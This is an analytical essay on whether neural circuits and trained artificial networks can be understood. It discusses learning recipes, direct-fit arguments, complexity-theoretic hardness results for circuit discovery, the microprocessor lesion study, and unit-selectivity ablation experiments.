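Their argument is weaker for other animals, because much of what animals do is not learned. Zador points out that foals walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. When a circuit develops with little help from experience, under a gigabyte of DNA contains the complete recipe for it. The recipe is for growing the circuit, though, and a biologist who could read all of it might still not know how the finished circuit controls digging.

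### Asking how the brain learns to work

Lillicrap and Kording want neuroscientists to look for the recipe anyway. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already proposed that the brain optimises many cost functions, which vary between regions and over development. Richards and colleagues set out a similar programme in 2019. Lindsay cites them for the view that neuroscientists should describe three things that designers of artificial networks specify. The objective function is the score that training is meant to improve. The learning rule determines how each connection changes to improve that score. The architecture is the arrangement of units and possible connections before learning.

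This programme would change which experiments researchers do. They would use recordings from the visual cortex to ask which objective, architecture and learning rule could have produced the activity. In a connectome, they would focus on large-scale anatomy and recurring wiring patterns, which genes probably specify, more than on the exact connections between individual cells. They would also switch cells on and off to disturb the signals that guide learning.

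The programme has an advantage, since a good recipe would cover every brain of a species and not just one animal's connections. But it leaves out much of what people want from neuroscience. Damage to the fusiform face area permanently impairs a person's ability to recognise faces. To explain why, we need to know what that area does in an adult and how other areas depend on it. Similarly, an engineer who knew the training recipe for an artificial face recogniser could produce another one, but she would not know from the recipe which units to change to stop the existing one confusing two people.

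The brain's recipe may also be hard to work out from its activity. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. A good match therefore does little to identify the recipe the brain used.

A process can be hard to understand even when its rule is short and fully known. Take the rule "multiply x by 1 − x, then by 4, and repeat". After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. The only obvious way to find out what the rule does is to run it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use this example of sensitivity to starting conditions and argue that learning in neural networks is opaque for related reasons. Each weight's update depends on all the other weights,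 which are changing too. In one experiment they describe, whether a network learned its task depended on one setting of the distribution that supplied its random initial weights. In another, an invisible change to a single training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

There is a problem with Lillicrap and Kording's contrast between learning rules that people understand and trained weights that they don't. People can write the rules down, use them and teach them. But Stein and Raidl find that even experts often can't foresee what a training run will do, so Feynman's standard of understanding is harder to meet. They suggest looking for coarser descriptions of learning, like the equations in ecology that can describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall although nobody can follow each hunt. If that worked for learning, it would be odd to rule out the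 same approach for trained networks.

### Is the brain just a very large fit?

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, doubt that the brain contains the simple rules that neuroscientists look for. They estimate that each cubic millimetre of cortex has about 300 million adjustable synapses, far more than any simple model needs. In their view, the brain uses this capacity to fit itself directly to a great many experiences. It then deals with a new face or sentence by interpolating between similar cases it has already met, without needing to discover the rule that generated them.

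Hasson and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had one input, one output and 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points scattered around a sine wave between −5 and 5. A formula with a single free parameter describes that wave everywhere. The network matched the formula on new points within the training range but failed on points beyond it, out to −15 and 15. They then retrained the network on data from the full range, which followed the sine wave in the middle and a random path elsewhere. This time the network did well, while the formula failed. They think real life is more like the second case, with no simple formula to find and so many examples that a learner rarely has to go beyond them.

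If they are right, searching the brain for elegant codes is a mistake. A researcher who found something like a sine wave inside the first network would have found a property of its training data. Hasson and colleagues also argue that networks are "glass boxes", not black boxes, because people specify the architecture, learning rule and objective, and can look up every weight. They think people call networks opaque only because they expect human-readable rules inside.

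But the first network does have a very short description. For x between −5 and 5, "it outputs the sine of x" predicts its answers nearly as well as all 180,600 weights do. The sine came from the data, but that doesn't make the description less accurate. The description doesn't explain how the units produce those answers, and neither does calling the network a glass box.

Hasson and colleagues compare direct fit to natural selection, a simple theory that explains how organisms come to suit their surroundings without predicting what those organisms will look like. The comparison is good, but it also counts against their conclusion. Blind natural selection produced the heart, and physiologists can still explain how a heart pumps blood, though they had to study hearts as well as evolution to do so. A circuit produced by blind fitting could likewise have parts with identifiable functions.

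It is also unclear how much of human ability comes from dense sampling. GPT-2, the language model that Hasson and colleagues discuss, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, or more than six billion words at six bytes each. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* suggests that a child may have heard 100 million words by the age of ten. Hasson and colleagues reply that children also see, act and deal with other people, and that genes may strongly constrain what they learn. But the more genes constrain learning, the more shared structure there should be for neuroscientists to find.

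### Explaining a memory without listing what is in it

Lillicrap and Kording are surely right that no short model can do everything a person does, if doing it requires millions of unrelated facts. But an explanation of how a system works doesn't have to reproduce everything the system does. For example, an engineer can explain how a hard disk stores and finds files without knowing what is in them.

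A tiny network shows that this can hold even when the facts are spread over all the weights. Suppose it has to answer 5 when its two inputs are (1, 1) and 3 when they are (1, −1). It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Each weight comes from multiplying each answer by that weight's input, adding the results and halving the total, which gives (5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4 and (5 − 3) ÷ 2 = 1. The first pair of inputs then gives 4 + 1 = 5 and the second gives 4 − 1 = 3. Neither weight alone stores either answer, but anyone who knows the method can predict that removing the second weight will make both answers 4. With 1,000 arbitrary answers and enough inputs to keep them apart, the weights would be as hard to shorten as the answers, but the explanation would stay the same length.

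Lillicrap and Kording come close to this point when they propose dividing theories of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data. They count learning rules and anatomy as principles, and nearly everything learned as data. In the tiny network, however, the trained system's method of retrieving an answer is also a compact principle. Whether the retrieval methods of large networks and brains can be separated so neatly from their contents is an empirical question. They might use a different method for every family of facts, and the list of methods would then also be very long. In Go, most of the task is judging positions well, so there may be no simple retrieval method behind the judgements.

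Trained networks can handle cases they have never seen, which is some reason to expect more than a list of facts. Hasson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned a set of images with randomly shuffled labels almost perfectly but was useless on new images. When trained with the correct labels, the same network could recognise new images. Only regularities in the world can explain the difference, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies such regularities with compressibility. On that account, a good explanation of a network exposes the structure that lets it generalise.

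The face-recognition network that Hasson and colleagues describe had 140 million parameters and trained on 200 million images of 145,200 numbers each. That is about 200,000 numbers of training data for every parameter, so the network can't have just stored its images. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes a large body of work that treats compression as the computational side of understanding, partly because any model that predicts well can also compress. But the network's compressed form still has 140 million parameters, which a person can't use as an explanation. A person needs a second, much shorter description in terms they can reason with.

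Lindsay expects that some description shorter than the full list of weights and activity must exist, and these results suggest she is right, at least about artificial networks. Researchers have also replaced large network models of visual neurons with much smaller ones. It is harder to establish whether people can use such descriptions. Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that a network trained on a complex task cannot be meaningfully understood, and Ramaswamy's work on hardness is relevant to that question. Lindsay would rather have neuroscientists apply their methods to artificial networks, turn the results into hypotheses about how the networks work, and test those hypotheses by changing the networks. She writes that if extensive efforts of this kind failed, neuroscientists should treat the failure as a relevant finding about their own goals.

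## Has anyone proved that neural circuits cannot be understood?

Nobody has proved that neural circuits cannot be understood. But Ramaswamy proved in 2019 that no fast method can always answer certain questions about them, if a famous conjecture in computer science is true. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved similar results about artificial networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

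Lindsay cites Ramaswamy's paper as formal proof of part of what makes the brain hard to understand. These proofs concern the difficulty of finding a short answer, which may well exist, whereas Lillicrap and Kording worried about the lack of a short description.

### When a search is hard

Suppose a network has 20 units, and someone wants the smallest group that still produces a certain behaviour when all the other units are off. Each unit is either in the group or out of it, so there are 2^20, or about a million, possible groups, and a computer can try them all. With 300 units, roughly the number of neurons in a tiny roundworm, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible groups, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

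A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions may still be easy if a method can find the answer without checking each one. Ramaswamy gives the example of finding the shortest route across a road network. The number of possible routes can grow exponentially with the number of places, but a standard method finds the shortest one in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of places.

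Computer scientists count a problem as easy if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. The class NP contains those for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if it was hard to find. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity: finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed clique by looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of that size.

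A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP. Finding cliques is NP-hard, and so are thousands of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any of them (the P ≠ NP conjecture). Even if they are right, NP-hardness describes only the worst case. Every fast method would fail on some instances, but those instances could be rare.

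### Ramaswamy's theorem

Ramaswamy imagines an experimenter who can do far more than any real laboratory. She has the complete connectome of one animal, can stimulate or silence any neurons while recording all the others, and learns after each experiment whether the animal performed the behaviour. He calls an understanding of the circuit "comprehensive" only if it lets someone quickly answer certain questions, of which he lists six. Three are about sets of neurons that are sufficient for the behaviour, such as the smallest set that produces it when all other neurons are silent. The other three are about sets that are necessary, meaning that silencing them always abolishes the behaviour.

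His proof turns the search for a clique into a question about a circuit. Suppose we want to find three mutual friends among Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee. Ann, Ben and Cal are all friends with each other, while Dee is friends only with Cal. The circuit has one neuron for each person and two-way connections between the neurons of friends. A sensory neuron makes all four fire once. After that, a person's neuron fires again only if the neurons of at least two of their friends have just fired. A motor neuron triggers the behaviour if all four fire together, or if three of them fire twice in a row.

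If the experimenter silences Dee, the other three neurons fire, each gets input from the other two, and all three fire again, so the behaviour occurs. If she silences Ann instead, Ben, Cal and Dee fire once, but only Cal gets input from both of the others, so only Cal fires again and the behaviour does not occur. Three of these neurons are enough for the behaviour only if they stand for three people who are all friends with one another.

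The same recipe works for any number of people and any size of clique. So a method that could always find small sufficient sets quickly would also find cliques quickly, and P would equal NP. Ramaswamy gives similar proofs for the other questions. The proofs still apply if the experimenter has a perfect simulation of the circuit. One of them uses a circuit made of separate modules, so modularity doesn't guarantee that a circuit will be easy to analyze.

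But anyone who has followed the example knows what each neuron does and can predict what will happen if the experimenter silences any set of them. That would still be true with a million people instead of four, although finding the smallest sufficient set might then be hopeless. We would understand the circuit by the usual standard of mechanistic understanding, but not by Ramaswamy's. His theorem shows that some questions about a circuit can be hard even when its mechanism is fully known.

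Ramaswamy states his result as a number of experiments, but the proof applies to the total work, including the work of deciding which experiments to do. Someone who knew the wiring and firing rules of the friendship circuit could search for the clique on a computer, then confirm it with a single experiment. For a large circuit, the obstacle would be the computing time, which might be impossibly long, rather than the number of experiments.

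He also makes an argument about experiments that doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. Most of the animals he considers have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. At one experiment per second, silencing each of 100 billion neurons once would take about 3,200 years. Any practical method therefore has to use far fewer experiments than there are neurons.

Ramaswamy describes a slightly less ambitious question that could be answered in a feasible number of experiments. Suppose an experimenter listed the neurons in any order and silenced them one after another. The behaviour occurs when none are silent and fails when all are, so at some point silencing one more neuron must stop it. To find such a point, she could start by silencing the first half of the list. If the behaviour survived, she would look in the second half, and otherwise in the first. By halving the range each time, she could get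 from 100 billion neurons to one in about 37 experiments. She would then have a set of neurons sufficient for the behaviour and one neuron that this set can't do without, though the set might also include many that do nothing useful. The first step silences half the brain, so nobody will try this on an animal.

Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, showed that four of the six questions are PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is worse than NP-hard. In their model, it is hard even to tell whether a given output neuron will ever fire, although every neuron follows a simple known rule and has at most six connections. This is hard because the circuits contain loops, so a circuit of 300 on-off neurons may pass through an enormous number of its 2 × 10^90 possible states before the output neuron fires. Real behaviour, such as recognising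 a smell, takes far less time, and a computer can easily simulate a known circuit of this kind for a few thousand steps. Ramaswamy's result is more relevant to such behaviour, because his circuits respond almost at once.

### Circuits in artificial networks

Ramaswamy suspected that a similar barrier might exist for deep networks, since nobody had extracted succinct algorithms from them. Adolfi and colleagues investigated this for multi-layer perceptrons, in which each layer of units feeds the next. The networks behind chatbots contain layers of this type. The table lists some of the questions Adolfi and colleagues studied.

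| What someone wants to find | How hard it is |
|---|---|
| A small set of units that, alone, gives the network's output for one input | NP-hard |
| A small set that does so for every possible input | Harder still, on standard assumptions |
| A small set whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient set | NP-hard |
| A sufficient set for one input, of any size, with one unit it can't do without | Fast method exists |
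| Units that respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another | Fast method exists |
| Whether the output survives the loss of any few units from a list of suspects | Manageable if the list is short |

The second question is harder than the first because even checking an answer takes too long. A network with 100 on-off inputs can receive about 10^30 different input patterns, and a set of units that matches the network on every pattern tested may fail on the next. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit looks right on the researchers' examples but not on others.

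They also explain why a popular automated method has had mixed success. The method removes components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal hardly changes the network's behaviour. Because it is fast, it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems in general, but it is well suited to the fifth question in the table. That would account for circuits that reproduce a behaviour but include unnecessary parts.

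The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. For many of the hard questions, it also remains under several kinds of approximation, such as accepting a set at most a fixed number of units larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues even rule out fast methods that are right in all but a small number of cases. That result still leaves open the possibility of a method that fails on a great many possible networks but works on nearly all the networks that people train.

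### Where the assumptions stand

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow, Bill Gasarch gives two main reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. Many people have looked for fast methods without success, and a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. He finds the second reason more compelling but considers neither a proof. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP and doubts that he will live to see a proof.

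A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has now been refuted. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms. It held that, for some fixed c above zero, any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. OpenAI published a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic then published its own, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Proofs that assumed the hypothesis no longer establish their results, though the results could still be true.

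Ramaswamy concludes that comprehensive understanding needs *exponentially* many experiments, but this doesn't follow from his only assumption, that P ≠ NP. That assumption rules out methods that take n² or n³ steps, but not one that takes 2^√n steps. 2^√n grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n. For 300 neurons, it is about 160,000, while 2^n is about 2 × 10^90.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis can no longer fill the gap. It implied that finding cliques takes exponential time, but the new algorithm gives a sub-exponential method, because we can rewrite a clique problem about n people as a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to n. Ramaswamy's theorem therefore shows only that, unless P = NP, no method always answers his questions in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

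This makes no practical difference so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large.

Sharma and Srivastava didn't assume the hypothesis either. Adolfi and colleagues state their main results in terms of NP-hardness and related classes, which don't depend on the hypothesis. But their conclusion that shallow networks remain hard needs a further assumption about problems with small parameters. The hypothesis would have implied that assumption, so its refutation leaves less reason to believe the assumption but doesn't show that it is false.

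### Are real networks among the hard cases?

Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while practical programs, such as those that solve logical formulas, work well on the problems people care about. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the method these programs already use. The programs' success is encouraging for interpretability because Adolfi and colleagues show that several of their NP-hard questions about single inputs can be translated efficiently into logical formulas, which researchers could then try to solve with existing programs.

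Ramaswamy acknowledges that his analysis covers only the worst case, but says that because his hard circuits look rather simple, it is natural to expect circuits with more complex jobs to be at least as hard. That isn't a safe inference. His circuits have a simple layout, but their connections can encode any pattern of friendships, including the hardest ones. Training and evolution don't choose connections to make cliques hard to find. Some animal circuits have turned out to be much easier to study. Sharma and Srivastava mention that silencing a single pair of neurons in fruit flies eliminated certain feeding behaviours.

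Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic about artificial networks. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the general questions easy, but think that the evidence so far "speaks against this". They note that current methods often find circuits that conflict with one another or don't have the expected effects. These results could arise because the problems are hard or because the methods are immature. Adolfi and colleagues don't want their theorems to "paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. They recommend looking for features of real networks that make the search easier, asking about parts larger than single units, and studying circuits that only approximately reproduce a network's output.

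Researchers can also avoid the search if they have a good idea of how a circuit works. Arnold and Robinson explained their integrator by the feedback between its two sides, without looking for the smallest set of cells that could hold the eye still. In Ramaswamy's example, a behaviour depends on a chain of groups of neurons, each of which makes the next fire. Someone who knows this can predict that silencing any whole group will stop the behaviour, without testing other combinations of neurons. He concludes that probing circuits without a theory may be infeasible in many cases, and wants theorists to work out which questions experimenters can feasibly answer.

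## Do neuroscience's methods explain machines that are fully open to inspection?

Ramaswamy asked what an ideal experimenter could find out. Real neuroscientists rely on a smaller set of standard methods. They damage part of a brain and see which abilities suffer, record what each cell responds to, measure correlations, average activity over regions and trace wiring. It is hard to judge how well these methods work, because nobody knows the right answer for a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried them on a machine for which engineers do know the right answer. (Kording later wrote with Lillicrap about whether networks can be compressed.)

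### Three video games as behaviours

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari game console. A team of enthusiasts had removed the casing from several of these chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, giving them the chip's complete connectome. A simulator based on this map reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

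Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of one animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they ran ten seconds of each game starting up.

They hoped to recover roughly what an electrical engineering student learns about processors. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Its adding circuit is built from one-bit adders, each one-bit adder from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors.

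They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time permanently on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Lesioning any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while lesioning any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped one. (These counts add up to one more than the total of 3,510.) Hoel, who retells the study, says 98 lesions stopped only Donkey Kong, and jokes that a similar result in a brain would get a young researcher into *Nature*.

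But no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. A made-up example shows how damage to one of them could still stop a single game. Suppose a lesion makes the adder always carry a 1 into the fours column of a binary sum. The chip still gets 4 for 2 + 2, because that sum needs the carry, but it gets 6 for 1 + 1. If Donkey Kong adds 1 and 1 while starting up, and the other two games only do sums that need the carry, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game that added 1 and 1 would fail too.

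Recording from single transistors was just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, like the firing of a neuron, and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But none of the five examples they present is directly involved in setting the brightness, and they suspect the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

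They then looked at the activity of a sample of 64 transistors together. Most pairs were barely correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was very bad at predicting how often many of them switched at once. Recordings from neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often hope it will tell them something about how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

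Averaging the switching over regions of the chip, much as a brain scanner averages over many cells, produced signals that looked a lot like real brain activity, with different rhythms in different regions. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation, and we can learn little from them about how information flows.

Jonas and Kording also used these averages to investigate which regions influence others. Their method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict another's later activity. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who did not already understand the chip could not have told the true links from the false ones.

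Two methods did better. One sorted the transistors in part of the chip into types according to their wiring. Some of the types made sense, such as one containing the transistors that store information between ticks of the clock. The other method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals that vary over time. When Jonas and Kording compared these with 25 signals they knew to be important, they found good matches for the chip's clock and for the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The method had therefore picked out real variables, but knowing only that the chip has a clock and sometimes reads and sometimes writes doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

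### Bad methods or an unintelligible machine?

Engineers understand the 6502 processor at every level, from its transistors to its instructions, so the failure of neuroscience's methods to explain it is not evidence that it is unintelligible. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a processor but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

This weakens one common reason for pessimism about the brain. If the methods give attractive but shallow results on a system that people understand, then similar results from the brain are poor evidence that it can't be understood, though they aren't evidence that it can be either. The chip's engineers had a great advantage because they designed it out of parts that already had names and purposes.

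Jonas and Kording were somewhat pessimistic. They remark that the difficulty of understanding deep learning may suggest that the brain is hard to understand too, if it learns in anything like the same way. This is a short version of the argument Hoel made seven years later, but it rests on artificial networks, and their study of the chip provides no evidence for it.

The study also tested methods used without much theory or follow-up. Jonas and Kording say that they would have learned far more from lesions if they had controlled the code the chip was running, and that knowing processors contain adders would have let them search for one. In the example above, an experimenter who could make the chip compute 1 + 1 and then 2 + 2 would soon suspect a faulty carry. Some neuroscientists have similar control over what they test. Researchers in Robinson's field could turn an animal's head at a chosen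 speed and measure one reflex, which is partly why they got further.

Jonas and Kording accept that chips differ from brains in several ways, and that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. A chip's transistors are all of one kind and behave identically every time, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which are noisy. A typical neuron also has many more inputs than a transistor, and brains can reorganise themselves after damage. But Jonas and Kording point out that many of these differences ought to make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to think the methods work better on brains.

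Their reply is fair for most of the methods but weaker for lesions. A processor is a general-purpose machine. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program on the cartridge, which the lesions never touched. A brain, like a trained network, stores at least part of what it has learned in its connections, so damage to them can remove part of a particular ability. Lesions could therefore be more informative in a brain or a trained network than they were in the chip.

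### Testing the tools on networks

Lindsay thinks artificial networks are better than a microprocessor for testing neuroscience's methods. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, so most of those methods apply to them with little adjustment. But ordinary networks have no brain waves, and most don't vary randomly from one trial to the next, so methods for studying either would be hard to test on them.

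Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, and Lindsay considers this an advantage when testing neuroscience's methods. Researchers who already know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing, and a tool passes a harder test if it reveals a mechanism nobody expected. Researchers studying a network have also recorded everything in it, so they can't blame a failure on missing signals, as neuroscientists often can when they haven't recorded from every brain region.

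Since researchers can check an analysis by changing the network, Lindsay proposes four grades of success:

1. The results are null or impossible to interpret.
2. The results offer some intuition but are too vague to act on.
3. The results are clear enough to guide a new experiment.
4. The new experiment confirms them.

Her example is a network that has to recognise handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. She analyses it with demixed principal component analysis, a method for finding combinations of units that each track one thing. Suppose one unit carries the digit signal plus the noise signal, and another carries the digit signal minus the noise signal. With a digit signal of 3 and a noise signal of 1, the units' values are 4 and 2. Each unit mixes the two signals, but the average of the units equals the digit signal whatever the noise, and half their difference equals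 the noise signal whatever the digit.

If the tool can't find such combinations in the network, it gets the lowest grade. If it can, the researcher removes the noise component, which in the example would set both units to 3. This should help the network recognise digits better, and if it does, the tool gets the top grade for this network. Lindsay proposes this procedure but does not report having run it. She wants researchers to choose the tools and networks beforehand and publish every result, including the failures.

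This is a much better standard than whether an analysis produces an appealing picture, but a tool could reach the top grade without explaining much. In the digit example, the experimenter would have shown that the network represents digits and noise separately and that the noise signal interferes, but still wouldn't know how the earlier layers separated the two.

Interventions can also mislead. *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes "localization illusions", in which an experiment wrongly ties a function to one part of a network. Researchers have sometimes changed a specific behaviour by altering weights outside the part their tests had identified as responsible for it. A convincing test therefore needs to compare changes to that part with changes elsewhere in the network.

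Lindsay and David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the inner workings of neural networks, made the case for such tests again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023). They argued that the tests would teach researchers about networks and brains, but most of all about the tools.

Researchers have since tested some tools in this way. Neuroscientists often judge a network as a model of the brain by how well it reproduces recordings from neurons. *System Identification of Neural Systems* replaced the recordings with activity from networks whose design was known, and checked whether the usual comparison methods could identify the right design. The methods' performance was "quite variable". Another popular method, representational similarity analysis, compares two systems by which stimuli produce similar activity in each. In *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks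 with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (2023), it did not consistently show whether networks trained on labelled or unlabelled images were more like the visual cortex of macaques.

### Does a selective unit matter?

For decades, neuroscientists have looked for cells that respond strongly to one kind of thing and assumed that these cells are important for recognising it. This is one of the field's oldest practices, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than any of the tools above.

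Morcos, Barrett and colleagues borrowed a measure of this selectivity from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They took a unit's average activity for the class of image that excites it most, subtracted its average for all the other classes, and divided the result by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (9 − 1) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.8. A unit scores 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

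They then silenced units one at a time and measured how much worse the network did. In networks that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In networks that sorted small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Networks that had memorised their training examples depended more on individual units than networks that had learned general patterns.

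Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that the result changes when accuracy is measured separately for each class. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Silencing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

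Selectivity predicted this kind of damage well, though it still predicted the overall loss poorly. The bed unit is also more convincing than a Donkey Kong transistor, because two independent kinds of evidence agree. The images that activate the unit contain beds, and removing it makes the network worse at recognizing places where people sleep.

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, asked what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity does not. One candidate, from Zhou and colleagues, is the total size of the unit's weights, which predicted both the overall loss and the worst loss in any one class. This measure helps in deciding which units to remove, but it does not show what a unit does.

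Silencing one unit at a time can also hide the importance of redundant units. If two units carry the same signal, removing one does no harm, but removing both may severely impair the network. Amjad, Liu and Geiger therefore silenced more and more units together in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018). Their results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial after all.

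In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised networks for selectivity during training. The networks largely managed without it, and some did better. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they suggested that selectivity in single units might be a "red herring". The training result shows that a network doesn't need selective units to do well, but a network that has developed them may still be using them, so there is good reason to look at the bed unit when studying how an existing network recognises bedrooms.

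Silencing class-selective units does more damage early in training than later, according to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). A unit that seems unimportant in a finished network may have helped it learn, and lesion studies in adult animals could miss a similar role for neurons.

These experiments count against the assumption that a strongly tuned cell must be important, but they give no reason to doubt that networks can be understood. Researchers found the flaw in the assumption by experimenting on networks, and they now have a better idea of when tuning is informative.

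### Who borrows from whom

Hoel argues that if neuroscience had made fundamental progress since 2000, AI researchers could simply use its techniques to understand their networks. He finds such transfers "piecemeal, rare, and unsatisfactory", and takes this as evidence that neuroscience has not made that progress. His example is a 2023 paper by the AI company Anthropic that he considered the best recent work on the black-box problem. By his count, only one of its 75 references resembles a traditional neuroscience paper.

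Lindsay largely shares his disappointment. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* reports that she told a 2023 workshop that neuroscience "is not delivering". She had expected people who built artificial neural systems to come to neuroscientists for help. She proposes merging the two fields and thinks neuroscience would benefit the most.

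The two fields seem to have more in common than Hoel's count implies. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) pairs their methods in a table. Neuroscientists stimulate or silence cells with electrodes and light, while AI researchers silence units or overwrite their activity. Neuroscientists decode what an animal sees from its brain activity, and AI researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from a network's layers. Both groups trace circuits and reduce the activity of many units to a few dimensions.

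*Trading places* notes that AI researchers often reinvent neuroscience's tools, so a resemblance between the two fields' methods doesn't prove borrowing. This supports Hoel's complaint that AI researchers are mostly on their own, but it counts against his conclusion, because the tools can't be worthless if people with perfect access to their networks end up with much the same ones. Researchers have also borrowed some tools explicitly, such as the selectivity measure that Morcos and colleagues used. Ideas that arrived through earlier work can be missing from a reference list, and a commentary listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page makes a similar point about neuroscience's influence on AI in general.

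*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which has Lindsay among its senior authors, argues that the borrowing should be more systematic. It sorts the tools of both fields by Marr's three levels and recommends different ones at each level. This is a plan for explaining networks, and it will be a good reply to Hoel only if it produces explanations that AI researchers would not otherwise have found.

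Hoel's test is also too hard on neuroscience. Much of the field's effort goes into getting signals out of a living brain and separating them from noise, and AI researchers don't need methods for that, however well they work. Other successes are too specific to transfer. An excellent account of how the brainstem holds the eye in position offers little to someone who wants to know how a chatbot does arithmetic. So a shortage of borrowed techniques is some evidence that neuroscience lacks general methods for explaining networks, as the chip study also suggests, but it is weak evidence that neuroscience has explained nothing.

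Neuroscientists can also borrow methods from research on artificial networks, and Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends several. One study she describes tested whether a vision network whose units feed signals back to one another uses an object's location to recognise it. The researchers ran the network on one image but replaced the feedback with feedback from an image where the object was somewhere else. If this impairs recognition more than a control change does, the location information must matter. Neuroscientists could look for the same use of location in a brain, even if its cells have no exact counterparts in the network.

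The psychologist Katharina Dobs and her colleagues used lesioning, a method from neuroscience, to study a neural network, and their work led to a prediction about the brain. The Transmitter reports that they trained one network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Lesions in its later layers impaired recognition of either faces or objects, but not both, although nobody had programmed the network to treat faces separately. They then trained a network to categorise food, expecting no such division because neuroscientists knew of no specialised food areas in the visual cortex. The division appeared anyway, and other teams later found areas of the human brain that specialise in food.

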